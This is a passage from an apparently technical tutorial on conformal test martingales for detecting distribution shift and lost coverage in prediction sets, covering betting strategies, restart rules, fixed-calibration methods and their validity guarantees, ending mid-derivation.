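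4. Add up the accounts to get W_t, then return to step 2.

Account −1 gains from small p-values, account 1 gains from large ones, and account 0 does not bet. The jumps keep some money in every account, so the strategy can recover if the departure changes direction. Vovk and colleagues note that, for the same reason, it works equally well with the sign of the score reversed.

Linear bets respond only to the average p-value. If the p-values cluster near 0 and 1 but still average 0.5 given the past, the Simple Jumper's bets remain fair and its wealth cannot reliably grow. This happens with signed forecast errors whose spread increases symmetrically. With absolute errors, the same change produces small p-values, which the Simple Jumper can detect. Each observation multiplies its wealth by at most 1.5, and it needs at least 11 observations to reach a wealth of 20, while the power bet with ε =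 0.5 can reach 20 with a single p-value of 1/1,600.

**The plug-in bet** estimates the density of past p-values and uses the estimate as the next betting function. It can respond to a peak anywhere in [0, 1]. *Plug-in martingales for testing exchangeability on-line* (Fedorova, Gammerman and colleagues, 2012) uses a smooth estimate and mirrors the data at 0 and 1 to reduce errors near the edges. Vovk uses a histogram with B bins, each of which starts with C imaginary p-values. If t_i of the t earlier p-values fell in bin i, the betting function in that bin is (C + t_i)/(C + t/B).

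### Five p-values by hand

Suppose the p-values 0.64, 0.25, 0.09, 0.04 and 0.16 arrive in that order. The power bet with ε = 0.5 multiplies wealth by 0.625, 1, 1.667, 2.5 and 1.25, for a final value of 3.26. The table gives wealth after each p-value for all four strategies. The plug-in histogram has two equal bins and starts with one imaginary p-value in each.

| p-value | Power bet | Mixture over powers | Simple Jumper | Two-bin plug-in |
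|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.98 | 0.67 |
| 0.09 | 1.04 | 0.79 | 1.01 | 0.67 |
| 0.04 | 2.60 | 1.56 | 1.16 | 0.80 |
| 0.16 | 3.26 | 1.82 | 1.38 | 1.07 |

The plug-in bettor loses money on the second p-value because the only earlier p-value was in the upper half. Replacing every p-value p with 1 − p doesn't change the final wealth of the Simple Jumper or the plug-in bet, but it reduces the final wealth of the power bet to 0.07 and of the mixture to 0.21.

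On real data the plug-in bet can do much better or somewhat worse than the mixture. Fedorova and colleagues tested both on 9,298 handwritten digits from US mail. The mixture finished with a capital of 2.0 × 10¹⁰ and the plug-in bet with 3.9 × 10⁸, because the p-values were mostly small and the extra flexibility reduced the plug-in bet's capital. On 6,435 satellite images the density of the p-values had a second peak, where power bets lose money. After the first 1,000 images the mixture had fallen to 0.013, while the plug-in bet had reached 3.7 × 10¹⁵. When they shuffled either dataset, both strategies finished at about 0.01.

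Fedorova and colleagues also prove that the long-run growth rate of the plug-in bet is at least that of any fixed, positive and continuous betting function. The theorem assumes that the distribution of the p-values stabilizes and that the density estimate converges to it. This guarantee is of little use for a single change, because the p-values eventually become uniform again as the reference sample grows, making the best long-run growth rate zero. The density estimate also includes all the uniform p-values from before the change, so it will adapt slowly if the change comes after a long stable period.

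The choice of score and bet can affect the final wealth as much as the data do. On 740 absenteeism records from a Brazilian courier company, a histogram bet by Vovk ended with a wealth of 100.5, while a version with two more attributes, a different score and more bins ended with 3,447. An operator who tries several versions and reports the best one loses the false-alarm guarantee, but can keep it by averaging the versions' wealths if they all bet on the same p-values.

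### Why the bettor must not see the raw data

The bettor can gain only because she is restricted to p-values. Suppose she instead watches coin tosses directly, and her next bet multiplies her wealth by a on heads and by b on tails. Independent tosses of any coin are exchangeable, so whatever has happened so far, the bet must satisfy θa + (1 − θ)b ≤ 1 for every heads probability θ between 0 and 1. Letting θ approach 1 gives a ≤ 1, and letting it approach 0 gives b ≤ 1, so her wealth can never rise.

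Ramdas, Ruf and colleagues (2021) prove in *Testing exchangeability* that if a game is fair or worse than fair to the bettor for every coin, it stays so when someone secretly chooses a new coin for each toss based on the earlier results. Choosing coins this way can produce any distribution over binary sequences. The bettor therefore can't expect to profit under any alternative she might hope to detect, just as she can't under the null hypothesis.

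P-values avoid the problem because their joint distribution is the same under every exchangeable law. The betting function has to satisfy only one constraint, that the area under its curve is 1, instead of one for each coin. The random numbers are essential because they often prevent a bettor who sees only the p-values from telling heads from tails. If heads counts as the higher score, a p-value of 0.3 can come from heads when at least 30% of the tosses so far are heads, or from tails when at most 30% are. Vovk points out that for binary data without randomization, any change in wealth would reveal the toss, which would bring back the original difficulty.

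In return, the operator must also ignore the raw data when deciding whether to stop. Suppose she tosses a fair coin twice and doesn't bet on the first toss. If the first toss is tails, the second p-value is U_2 after another tails and U_2/2 after heads, so it tends to be small. If she watches the tosses, she can stop with a wealth of 1 when the first is heads and make one power bet with ε = 0.5 when it is tails. Her expected final wealth is then 1.10, above the permitted 1. An alarm that goes off when wealth reaches a threshold is safe, because wealth depends only on the p-values. But the guarantee no longer applies if the operator changes the bet after noticing something odd in the data.

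### An e-process for binary data

Ramdas and colleagues avoid the impossibility differently. They let the bettor see every toss and extend the earlier two-coin e-process to every possible coin. In the game against each coin, her wealth is the likelihood of the data under her own prediction strategy divided by their likelihood under that coin. The lowest wealth, which is the one that counts, belongs to the coin that fits best. Its heads probability is the observed frequency k/t, so

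E_t = (likelihood under the bettor's strategy) / ((k/t)^k × (1 − k/t)^(t−k)),

where k is the number of heads in t tosses. Because every exchangeable distribution over infinite binary sequences is a mixture of coins, the guarantee extends to all of them. It also holds for stopping rules that use the raw data.

Suppose the bettor predicts strict alternation, starting with tails, and is right five times. The numerator is 1 and the denominator is (2/5)² × (3/5)³ ≈ 0.035, so E_5 is about 29 and an alarm with a threshold of 20 goes off. Their main e-process uses a less rigid strategy, which predicts each toss from how often heads has followed the latest result, with half an imaginary observation added to each count. This strategy suits data in which one outcome affects the next, and the e-process rejects exchangeability for 4,404 days of rain data from north London.

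This strategy can also detect a change in the heads probability, even though the tosses are independent. Suppose 5,000 tosses with a heads probability of 0.1 precede 5,000 with a probability of 0.4. Because heads are more common in the second half, the full record shows heads about 34% of the time after a head but 22% of the time after a tail. In the simulation by Ramdas and colleagues, the e-process passed 10²⁰. In Vovk's earlier simulation of the same change, the conformal test martingale without advance knowledge reached about 10¹⁹⁵. Each result comes from a single run, but a gap this large must be due to the methods. Ramdas and colleagues also sketch an e-process designed to detect such changes, in which the bettor estimates separate frequencies before and after each of several candidate change points.

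An operator whose data are coverage errors from a fixed threshold can use this kind of e-process instead of p-values. It extends to any finite set of outcomes, but the operator would first have to sort continuous scores into categories.

### Restarting the bets

A bettor slowly loses money when there is no change to detect. On one shuffled version of the digits, the conformal test martingale that Vovk reports ended at 0.0142. If a change had occurred then, wealth would have needed to grow about 1,400-fold to reach 20, instead of 20-fold from a fresh start. Two older rules from industrial quality control avoid this by letting the betting restart at any time. Both need a test martingale that never falls to zero.

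The conformal CUSUM rule (short for cumulative sum) uses the best starting time in hindsight. Its statistic is the largest value of W_t/W_i over all earlier times i, and the operator can update it with

G_t = f_t(p_t) × max(1, G_{t−1}), with G_0 = 0.

The conformal Shiryaev–Roberts rule adds up these ratios instead of taking the largest:

R_t = f_t(p_t) × (1 + R_{t−1}), with R_0 = 0.

Each rule raises an alarm when its statistic reaches γ. Applying the power bet to the five p-values in the table gives a final value of 5.21 for the CUSUM statistic, 18.05 for the Shiryaev–Roberts statistic, and 3.26 for the ordinary wealth.

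R_t is an e-detector of the kind described earlier, the total wealth of bettors who enter one at a time, so the average run length is at least γ. G_t never exceeds R_t, so CUSUM never raises an alarm earlier and has the same guarantee. Volkhonskiy and colleagues proposed the conformal CUSUM in 2017, thought it lost the original martingale's theoretical guarantee, and checked it by simulation. Vovk proved the run-length bound in 2019.

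Vovk also proves that if the operator restarts either rule after every alarm, false alarms make up at most a fraction 1/γ of observations in the long run. A bound on the average run length is not enough to guarantee this. Suppose the gap before the k-th alarm is 1 with probability 1 − 1/k², and (γ − 1)k² + 1 otherwise. Every gap then has mean γ, but long gaps become so rare that they eventually stop, after which there is an alarm at every observation. The proof therefore has to use how these rules choose their alarm times.

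The bound is conservative for CUSUM, because the Shiryaev–Roberts rule also satisfies it and raises alarms much more often. An operator can find a lower threshold by feeding uniform random numbers to the betting strategy and measuring the run length, since real p-values have that distribution when the data are exchangeable. In *Validity and efficiency of the conformal CUSUM procedure*, Vovk, Nouretdinov and Gammerman (2024) construct a betting function for which wealth has the same distribution as a likelihood ratio between two known distributions, so operators can set the threshold using existing results for the classical CUSUM.

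### How new data hide a change

After a change, the new scores join the reference sample, so later scores look less unusual. In the extreme case, every new score is larger than every old one, and if T observations came before the change, the m-th p-value after it is uniform between 0 and m/(T + m). With T = 100, the first new p-value is below 0.01. After 100 new observations the p-values range up to 0.5, and after 900 up to 0.9.

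The effect of a milder change on the p-values fades in the same way. In the earlier example, the standard deviation of normally distributed forecast errors rises by 28%. At first, 20% of the p-values computed from absolute errors fall below 0.1. The share drops to about 14% once the reference sample contains as many new scores as old ones, and to under 11% once it contains nine times as many. These figures assume a large reference sample.

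Vovk and his co-authors call this effect decay. It also explains why the evidence against a constant miss rate in the last section was limited. According to *Validity and efficiency of the conformal CUSUM procedure*, decay is inevitable in any test of this null hypothesis and does not by itself mean the test is inefficient. The observations after the change are exchangeable among themselves, so the evidence comes only from their contrast with the earlier ones.

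CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts do not remove the effect, because they restart only the betting, and each new score is still ranked against all the data since the beginning. A long history before the change delays the decay, but under gradual drift new scores enter the sample before the contrast becomes large.

Decay is most dangerous when the alarm and the prediction sets use different samples. When both use the growing sample, coverage recovers as the p-values return to normal. But if the operator set the threshold for the prediction sets once, they keep missing 20% of outcomes even as the p-values return to normal, so the absence of an alarm is no evidence that coverage has recovered. Keeping the reference sample fixed prevents the decay, but the p-values are then no longer independent.

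### Alarms without a loss of coverage

Exchangeability is a much stronger condition than correct coverage, and data can violate it in harmless ways. Fedorova and colleagues describe images whose random noise decreases over time, so new images become easier to classify and the p-values cluster near 1. A plug-in bet or the Simple Jumper can raise an alarm, even though a fixed prediction threshold would cover more outcomes than before. A power bet would lose money on the same data, so a bettor who wants to detect only worsening predictions has a reason to prefer it.

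The speed of an alarm and the kinds of shift that trigger it depend heavily on the score. One score in *Retrain or not retrain* measures only the distance from an input to the nearest training example. It uses neither outcomes nor predictions, yet it gave the fastest alarms of all the scores in an experiment on wine data. Such a score can trigger an alarm for covariate shift that the model handles well. Scores built from prediction errors tend not to respond to that kind of shift, but an alarm still does not identify the cause. *Testing for concept shift online* (2020) notes that these martingales may respond to changes in label frequencies as well as to concept shift.

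Dependence over time can violate exchangeability without any drift. The earlier demand forecasts miss only during the day, and their average coverage stays at the promised level. But their scores follow a daily cycle, and a bettor who learns this cycle from the p-values can make money from the first week. An alarm on hourly data may therefore reflect only the difference between day and night.

The alarm can also miss a loss of coverage. If the distribution changed before the first score in the reference sample, all the scores come from the new distribution and may be exchangeable. If they are, the p-values are uniform, and the alarm goes off with no more than its usual false-alarm probability, however badly the prediction sets perform. To detect such a change, the operator has to start the reference sample with the original calibration scores.

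## Keeping the calibration sample fixed

An alarm can compare every new score with the same n calibration scores, which keeps data from after a change out of the reference sample. The ranks of successive scores are then dependent, and a bettor who treats them as independent can make money even when nothing has changed. Two methods from 2026 correct this problem. One reduces the payoff of every bet to cover the error in the calibration sample, and the other calculates the exact probability of each rank.

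### Why the ranks are dependent

From here on, s_t is the t-th score after calibration and u_t is the share of calibration scores that are at most s_t. A large score gives a u_t close to 1, whereas it gave a small p-value in the last section. The rank is R_t = 1 + n × u_t, a whole number from 1 to n + 1.

The n calibration scores divide the possible scores into n + 1 gaps, and a new score's rank is determined by the gap it falls into. By chance, some gaps contain more probability than others. The gap that the first new score falls into is probably one of the larger ones, so the second score is more likely to fall there too. With n = 99, two new scores share a gap with probability 2/101, about twice the 1/100 that independent ranks would give.

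The dependence between any two p-values from the same calibration sample is weak, but it adds up. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, prove that their correlation is exactly 1/(n + 2), where n is the number of calibration points, and that it stays the same if one function transforms both. The variance of a sum of 3n such p-values is therefore about four times what it would be under independence. With that many p-values and large n, Fisher's combination test, which sums their logarithms, has a false-alarm rate of 20.5% instead of 5%. The rate approaches 50% as the number of test points per calibration point grows.

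*Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) notes that when the calibration sample size n is fixed, the distribution of the observed p-values does not converge to uniform, however many test points arrive. Gazin, Blanchard and Roquain (2023), in *Transductive conformal inference with adaptive scores*, give the extreme case of a single calibration score. Out of 1,000 new scores, the number that exceed it is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 1,000.

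To a bettor, the dependence looks like a bias. Given one calibration sample, the average of the values u_t is 0.5 plus an error whose standard deviation across samples is 1/√(12n), or 0.029 for n = 100. If the error is one standard deviation, a bettor who learns its direction from past ranks can raise her wealth to 20 after about 6n observations. She is certain to raise a false alarm eventually. The earlier bets on coverage errors had this problem only when the miss rate was too high, but a bettor who can bet in both directions profits from nearly every calibration sample.

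### Charging each bet a fee

Shaer, Bar and colleagues (2026), in *Testing For Distribution Shifts with Conditional Conformal Test Martingales*, remove this profit with a fee. If the bettor knew the distribution function F of the scores before the change, F(s_t) would be uniform and the factor 1 + λ_t(F(s_t) − 0.5) would be a fair bet. She knows only the calibration sample's version of it, u_t. However, the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − ρ over calibration samples, the two differ by at most

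c = √(ln(2/ρ)/(2n))

at every possible score simultaneously. The conditional conformal test martingale therefore multiplies wealth by

1 + κ × (λ_t(u_t − 0.5) − |λ_t| × c), with κ = 1/(0.5 + c).

The bettor chooses λ_t between −1 and 1 before seeing s_t. A positive λ_t is a bet on large scores, and a negative one is a bet on small scores. The constant κ scales the bet so that the factor stays between 0 and 2.

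We can show that the bet is valid by splitting u_t − 0.5 into u_t − F(s_t) and F(s_t) − 0.5. If nothing has changed, F(s_t) − 0.5 averages zero. If the band holds, u_t differs from F(s_t) by at most c, so λ_t × (u_t − F(s_t)) is at most |λ_t| × c, which equals the fee. The expected factor is then at most 1 given this calibration sample and all observations since, up to time t − 1, and Ville's inequality limits the false-alarm probability to δ.

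*Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (Liu, Prinster and Orabona, 2026) compares the fee to a tax because the bettor pays it whatever the outcome. The table shows the size of the fee for ρ = 0.05 and λ_t = 0.5.

| Calibration size n | Fee c | Factor when u_t = 0.9 | Factor when u_t = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.30 | 1.06 | 0.81 |
| 100 | 0.14 | 1.21 | 0.89 |
| 1,000 | 0.043 | 1.33 | 0.96 |
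| 10,000 | 0.014 | 1.38 | 0.99 |
| F known | 0 | 1.40 | 1.00 |

Wealth can grow steadily only if the average of u_t after the change differs from 0.5 by more than c. In the earlier example, the standard deviation of normally distributed forecast errors rises by 28%, which doubles the miss rate to 20%. The average of u_t for absolute errors then rises to about 0.579, a difference of 0.079. With n = 1,000, subtracting c leaves 0.036 of this difference, and log wealth grows about a fifth as fast as it would if the bettor knew F. With fewer than about 300 calibration scores, c typically exceeds 0.079, so the bettor cannot expect to profit even though coverage has fallen to 80%.

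The fee also reduces wealth before any change, since every nonzero bet incurs it. Shaer and colleagues learn λ_t with the online Newton step, which moves the bet in the direction that would have increased wealth, and they set the bet to zero whenever the rule gives a value below 0.1. Liu and colleagues choose the bets with a portfolio that restarts at every step, which removes the need for such a cut-off.

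The guarantee depends on the calibration sample. With probability at least 1 − ρ the band holds and the false-alarm probability is at most δ. In the remaining cases it could be as high as 1. The overall false-alarm probability is therefore at most

(1 − ρ) × δ + ρ = δ + (1 − δ)ρ.

With δ = ρ = 0.05, the overall limit is 9.75%. To lower it to 5%, an operator can set ρ = 0.025 and δ = 0.0256. This raises the alarm threshold from 20 to 39 and, for n = 1,000, the margin from 0.043 to 0.047.

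### The exact odds of the next rank

Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales*, need no fee because they use the dependence itself. Let N_j be the number of earlier scores since calibration with rank j. If nothing has changed, then

P(R_t = j | past ranks) = (1 + N_j)/(n + t).

The derivation replaces every score s with F(s), which leaves the ranks unchanged and makes the scores uniform between 0 and 1. The n calibration scores cut this interval into n + 1 pieces with lengths w_1, …, w_(n+1). A new score has rank j exactly when it falls into the j-th piece, so given the lengths, the ranks of new scores are independent and each equals j with probability w_j.

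Although the lengths are unknown, we can derive their distribution. The n sorted uniform points have a constant joint density, and the lengths between them are a linear function of the points, so the lengths are uniformly distributed over all lists of n + 1 nonnegative numbers that add up to 1. This is the Dirichlet distribution with all parameters equal to 1.

Each observed rank updates this distribution. The probability of the past ranks given the lengths is the product of w_j^(N_j) over all j. Multiplying the constant density by this product gives another Dirichlet distribution, with parameters 1 + N_j. The mean of w_j is then 1 + N_j divided by the sum of all the parameters, which is (n + 1) + (t − 1) = n + t. This gives (1 + N_j)/(n + t), as claimed.

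A counting argument gives the same answer and shows that exchangeability is enough. The new score is equally likely to take any of the n + t positions among the n + t − 1 earlier scores, including the calibration scores. The N_j earlier scores in piece j split it into N_j + 1 positions, so N_j + 1 of the n + t positions give rank j. Gazin and colleagues proved in 2023 that conformal p-values follow this law, known as a Pólya urn. The urn starts with one ball of each of n + 1 colours, and each drawn ball goes back with another of the same colour. Both arguments assume that no scores are tied, or that random numbers break the ties.

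Suppose the calibration errors of the demand forecast are 0.4, 1.2, 2.1 and 3.0 megawatts. The first new error then has probability 1/5 of taking each of the five ranks. If it is 2.5 megawatts, its rank is 4. The second new error, ranked against the same four calibration errors, then has probability 2/6 of taking rank 4 and 1/6 of taking each other rank.

These probabilities set the bettor's odds. Before each score she picks a distribution q over the n + 1 ranks, and when rank j occurs her wealth is multiplied by q_j × (n + t)/(1 + N_j). The expected factor under the exact law is the sum of the q_j, which is 1, so her wealth is a test martingale, which Kuang and Xia call a predictive rank martingale. In the example, if she gives rank 4 a probability of 0.5 for the second error, divides the rest equally, and rank 4 occurs, her wealth is multiplied by 0.5/(2/6) = 1.5. If the odds were still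 based on a probability of 1/5 for each rank, the factor would be 2.5, and its expected value before the rank was known would be 1.25 even with no change in the data.

An alarm raised when wealth reaches 1/δ therefore has a false-alarm probability of at most δ for every n, when both the calibration sample and the new data are random. As with the growing sample, the guarantee holds only if the bettor chooses q using past ranks alone, not the raw scores.

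### The exact odds of the next coverage error

The rule for coverage errors is a corollary. A prediction set misses the outcome exactly when the new score's rank is one of the m = n + 1 − k highest. Adding up the probabilities of these excluded ranks gives

P(next set misses | past ranks) = (m + errors so far)/(n + t).

The rule depends only on the number of errors, so a bettor who sees only the error record can use it. Gazin and colleagues derive the rule by reducing the urn's colours to two. Marques (2023), in *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction*, proves it directly by the counting argument.

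With n = 200 and α = 0.1, m is 20, and the rule gives the same probabilities as the earlier Beta distribution, as if the record had started with 201 predictions, 20 of them errors.

Using the exact odds can change whether the alarm is raised. Suppose that 150 of the first 1,000 sets miss, the alarm threshold is 20, and two bettors both back a miss rate of 15%. The first bets at odds fixed by α = 0.1, so every miss multiplies her wealth by 1.5, and she finishes with about 206,000. The second bets at the exact odds. Her first miss also multiplies her wealth by about 1.5, but by the end the fair probability of a miss has risen to 14.2%, and a miss multiplies her wealth by only 1.06. She finishes with 19, just below the threshold. Neither total depends on the order of the misses.

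The second figure is the right one for judging whether anything has changed since calibration. The standard deviation found earlier for this case is about 23 misses, so 150 is only 2.2 standard deviations above the expected 99.5. An operator who has promised a miss rate of 10% may care more about the first figure, since the sets probably miss too often, whether because of drift or an unlucky calibration sample. The exact odds correct the false alarms from unlucky samples by changing the null hypothesis from "the miss rate is at most α" to "the new data resemble the calibration data".

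A bettor using the exact odds can detect a change that happened before the first prediction, because the calibration sample provides a baseline for comparison. The earlier martingale, which tests for a constant but unknown miss rate, cannot detect such a change.

### Order and dispersion

With 1,000 calibration scores there are 1,001 ranks, far too many for the bettor to learn a separate probability for each. Kuang and Xia reduce the choice to a single number by fixing a feature in advance. A feature is a function h that gives a score to every position u between 0 and 1, with values that differ by at most 1. The payoff is the feature's value at the observed position minus its mean under the exact law,

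Z_t = h((R_t − 1)/n) − Σ_j ((1 + N_j)/(n + t)) × h((j − 1)/n),

and wealth changes by the factor 1 + λ_t Z_t, with λ_t between −1 and 1. The payoff has mean zero when nothing has changed, so any feature and any way of learning λ_t from past ranks keep the false-alarm guarantee. Kuang and Xia learn it with the online Newton step, as Shaer and colleagues do.

The order feature, h(u) = u − 0.5, detects whether new scores tend to be larger or smaller than the calibration scores. Its average after a change is the probability that a new score exceeds a random calibration score, minus one half. In the example with four calibration errors, the feature has a mean of 0.04 after a first rank of 4, so a second rank of 4 yields 0.25 − 0.04 = 0.21.

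The dispersion feature, h(u) = |2u − 1| − 0.5, is positive in both tails and negative in the middle. It detects scores that spread out or bunch together without moving up or down on average. If signed forecast errors are normally distributed around zero and their standard deviation grows by a factor σ, the order feature still averages zero, but the dispersion feature averages (2/π) × arctan(σ) − 0.5, which is 0.126 for σ = 1.5.

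An operator who already uses absolute errors may not need the dispersion feature. If errors are symmetric around zero, taking the absolute value turns a position u into |2u − 1|, so the order feature on absolute errors measures the same thing as the dispersion feature on signed errors. With signed errors, the dispersion feature matters a great deal. The choice of method does too, because the band method also bets on u − 0.5 and cannot detect a symmetric change in spread. Splitting the starting wealth equally between the two features covers both cases and lowers log wealth by at most log 2 relative to the better feature.

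In this method, the evidence fades even with a fixed calibration sample. If the change comes right after calibration, the average payoff at step t is about (n + 1)/(n + t) times its initial value, because the fair odds adapt to the new ranks. With n = 1,000, it has halved after 1,000 observations. With a growing reference sample, the decay is in the ranks instead, and the average p-value returns towards 0.5 at almost exactly the same rate, n/(n + t).

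Observations before the change slow the decline in the average payoff. If T observations precede the change, the average payoff at the m-th observation after it is (n + T + 1)/(n + T + m) times its starting value. A long period before the change therefore acts like extra calibration data, even though the calibration sample stays fixed.

The fee in the band method stays constant, so if the shift is larger than the fee, the bettor keeps profiting for as long as the shift lasts. For the forecast errors whose spread rises by 28%, with n = 1,000 and a change at the start, the exact odds give a larger average advantage than the band method for roughly the first 1,200 observations, and a smaller one afterwards. The exact odds are the better choice here, because an alarm that needs more than 1,200 observations to detect a doubled miss rate is of little use. With a fixed n, no distribution-free alarm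 can make detection certain, including one that uses the exact odds.

### Three guarantees

The two methods give different guarantees about the same 5%. Suppose many operators each have their own calibration sample and there is no drift.

- **Marginal validity:** at most a share δ of all operators ever get a false alarm. The predictive rank martingale guarantees this.
- **Validity for most samples:** for at least a share 1 − ρ of operators, the calibration sample is such that the false-alarm probability is at most δ. The band method guarantees this.
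- **Validity for every sample:** each operator's false-alarm probability is at most δ, whatever the calibration sample turned out to be.

Bates and colleagues explain the difference between the first two in similar terms. Marginal validity means that a system works on average across researchers with different datasets, which may not satisfy an individual researcher, who has only one. They use "calibration-conditional validity" for validity that holds for most samples. Similarly, conformal prediction guarantees coverage on average over calibration samples. Bian and Barber (2022) report in *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference* that split conformal prediction also achieves coverage for most samples, but that some other methods cannot guarantee this without further assumptions.

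Marginal validity limits how many operators can have a high false-alarm probability. If the average probability is at most 5%, at most one operator in ten can have a probability of 50% or more, since a larger share would push the average above 5%. The average is the relevant measure for someone who runs hundreds of separately calibrated models, but a hospital with a single diagnostic model has more reason to prefer a guarantee that holds for most calibration samples.

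Validity for every sample sounds best, but Kuang and Xia prove that it makes an alarm useless if it has to hold for all distributions. The probability of an alarm after a shift can then never exceed δ, however large the shift and however long the alarm runs. The proof is short:

1. Fix any calibration sample d and any distribution Q that the data might follow after a shift.
2. Build a distribution P′ that draws from Q with probability 1 − ε and otherwise picks one of the n values in d at random.
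3. Under P′, the sample d has a positive probability of at least (ε/n)^n. The guarantee therefore has to hold for d, and if new data also come from P′, the alarm goes off with probability at most δ.
4. The first t observations from P′ all come from Q with probability (1 − ε)^t. Data from Q therefore set off the alarm by time t with probability at most δ + tε.
5. This is true for every ε above 0, so the probability is at most δ. It is true for every t, so it is also at most δ for an alarm that runs forever.

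For an alarm with sample d, the shifted data are almost indistinguishable from data under P′, where nothing has changed and d was an extremely improbable draw. With n = 1,000 and ε = 0.001, the probability in step 3 can be as low as 10⁻⁶⁰⁰⁰. Such cases barely affect the other guarantees because they contribute almost nothing to an average or to the share ρ, but a guarantee for every sample must hold in these cases too.

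Even if distributions with point masses are excluded, the same conclusion holds for almost every calibration sample, because the same steps work when P′ mixes Q with any density that is positive everywhere. An operator who wants more than validity for most samples has to assume something about the distribution.

### How far the band method exceeds its nominal level

Kuang and Xia criticize the band method because a guarantee for most calibration samples does not imply marginal validity at the same δ. Shaer and colleagues used δ = 0.05 and ρ = 0.1 in their simulations with artificial shifts. These values give an overall bound of 14.5%, and with ρ = 0.1, no choice of δ lowers it to 5%. Kuang and Xia also correct the printed theorem, which conditions on a history that changes with t, although the guarantee is meant to condition only on the calibration sample.

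They then show that the overall false-alarm probability can exceed δ. In their first counterexample, the scores are continuous, with n = 5, ρ = 0.9 and δ = 0.01, and the false-alarm probability is at least 1.22%. However, nobody would use a band that may fail 90% of the time. The result also doesn't violate the guarantee, because the bound δ + (1 − δ)ρ is about 90% for these values.

For sensible settings and continuous scores, the excess is very small. The bet is linear in u_t, so it remains valid as long as the *average* difference between u_t and F(s_t) is at most c, even if the band fails somewhere. That average difference behaves like the error in the mean of n uniform random numbers, and the probability that it exceeds c is at most 2 × (ρ/2)³. For ρ = 0.1 this is 0.00025, which limits the overall false-alarm probability to about 5.02% instead of 14.5%. In simulations with normally distributed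 scores, Kuang and Xia found no false-alarm rate above 5%.

The same calculation shows that the correction is larger than necessary. For n = 1,000, the average difference has a standard deviation of 0.009, so a correction of about 0.018 would be enough for 95% of calibration samples. The correction from the band is 0.043 because the band bounds the largest error at any score.

The second counterexample is more serious. The scores are tosses of a fair coin, coded 0 and 1, with n = 1,000, ρ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. The distribution never changes, yet the released code for the band method raised an alarm within 200 observations in all 5,000 runs. The predictive rank martingale with the order feature did so in 3.4% of them. The band method fails here because of ties. About half the calibration scores are at most 0 and all of them are at most 1, so u_t is about 0.5 after a 0 and exactly 1 after a 1.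 Its average is about 0.75, which gives the bettor an advantage of 0.25, and the method deducts only 0.039 from this.

This contradicts the theorem of Shaer and colleagues, which they state for any distribution of the scores. The band holds, but the proof also needs F(s_t) to average 0.5, which is false when scores can be tied. Liu and colleagues assume a continuous distribution, which rules out ties. An operator can break ties by attaching an independent random number to every score, including the calibration scores, as Kuang and Xia do. This is essential for rounded scores and for any score that takes only a few values, such as a record of coverage errors.

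## Separating harmful drift from harmless drift, with and without labels

Alarms that test whether new scores resemble old ones can go off when coverage has hardly fallen, or has even risen. To be alerted only to harmful changes, an operator can include the harmless ones in the null hypothesis. The null hypothesis can allow the miss rate to rise by a set amount, or allow the inputs to change as long as their relation to the outcomes stays the same. Both options require true outcomes, which often arrive late or not at all.

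### A tolerance for lost coverage

Podkopaev and Ramdas let the miss rate rise by a tolerance ε before a change counts as harmful. Their null hypothesis is

deployed risk ≤ source risk + ε,

where "source" means the conditions before deployment and "risk" means the expected value of a loss between 0 and 1. For prediction sets, the loss is the coverage error and the risk is the miss rate. If the sets missed 10% of outcomes before deployment and ε is 5 percentage points, a rise to 14% is harmless and a rise to 16% is harmful.

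The operator knows neither risk exactly, so the alarm compares two bounds:

1. From a labelled sample collected before deployment, compute an upper bound U on the source risk that fails with probability at most δ_S.
2. After each new outcome, compute a lower bound L_t on the deployed risk. The probability that L_t ever exceeds the deployed risk must be at most δ_T.
3. Raise an alarm when L_t > U + ε.

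If the null hypothesis is true, a false alarm requires at least one bound to fail, so its probability is at most δ_S + δ_T. Bounds that hold at all times simultaneously form a confidence sequence, and betting is one way to construct one. The operator runs a coverage bet against every possible limit on the miss rate, and L_t is the highest limit for which the bet's wealth has reached 1/δ_T.

Podkopaev and Ramdas tested this on simulated data with two overlapping classes. The rarer class made up 25% of the source data, and they varied its share after deployment from 10% to 90%. Their set-up implies that the classifier gets 33% of the rarer class and 6% of the other wrong, which gives a source error rate of 12.7%. The error rate rises by 5 points, the tolerance they chose, when the rarer class reaches a share of 44%, and it falls if that share drops below 25%. They drew 2,000 observations at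 each of 20 shares and repeated this 250 times. The betting bound detected harmful shifts most often. With 1,000 source observations, U was about 2.5 points above the estimated source risk, so the error rate must be more than 7.5 points above that estimate before an alarm becomes likely.

They also tested a network trained on clean handwritten digits, with a tolerance of 10 points. Of the distortions they tried, only moving the digits within the frame was consistently harmful, although it looks the mildest to a person.

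The operator can find U for a conformal threshold without a second labelled sample, because the Beta distribution introduced earlier describes the source miss rate. With n = 1,000 and α = 0.1, the miss rate is below 11.9% for 97.5% of calibration samples.

The operator can also fix the limit in advance, say at 15%, and use the ordinary coverage bet with 0.15 in place of α. This solves most of the problem with unlucky calibration samples. With n = 200 and no drift, the miss rate exceeds 10% in about 47% of calibration samples, but it exceeds 15% in only about 1.5%. However, a higher limit delays the alarm. If the miss rate rises to 20%, a bettor who knows the new rate needs about 67 observations with a limit of 10%, 116 with 12% and 330 with 15%. With the 15% limit, a permanent rise to 14% would never count as harmful.

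### Current risk and average risk

When the distribution keeps drifting, the deployed risk changes over time. Podkopaev and Ramdas then monitor the running risk, the average of the miss probabilities at all steps so far. The betting bound they use assumes a constant risk, so they replace it with an empirical-Bernstein bound, which allows the risk to vary.

To see how this bound works, let r_i be the miss probability at step i, and let e_i be a guess at err_i based on earlier data. For any λ between 0 and 1, define

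M_t = exp(λ × Σ(err_i − r_i) − ψ(λ) × V_t), with ψ(λ) = −log(1 − λ) − λ and V_t = Σ(err_i − e_i)².

The proof that M_t is the wealth of a bettor whose bets are fair or worse rests on the inequality exp(λx − ψ(λ)x²) ≤ 1 + λx, which holds for all x ≥ −1. Set x = err_i − e_i and multiply both sides by exp(λ(e_i − r_i)). The expected factor at step i is then at most exp(λ(e_i − r_i)) × (1 + λ(r_i − e_i)), and this is at most 1 because 1 + y ≤ exp(y). By Ville's inequality, with probability at least 1 − δ_T the following holds at every t:

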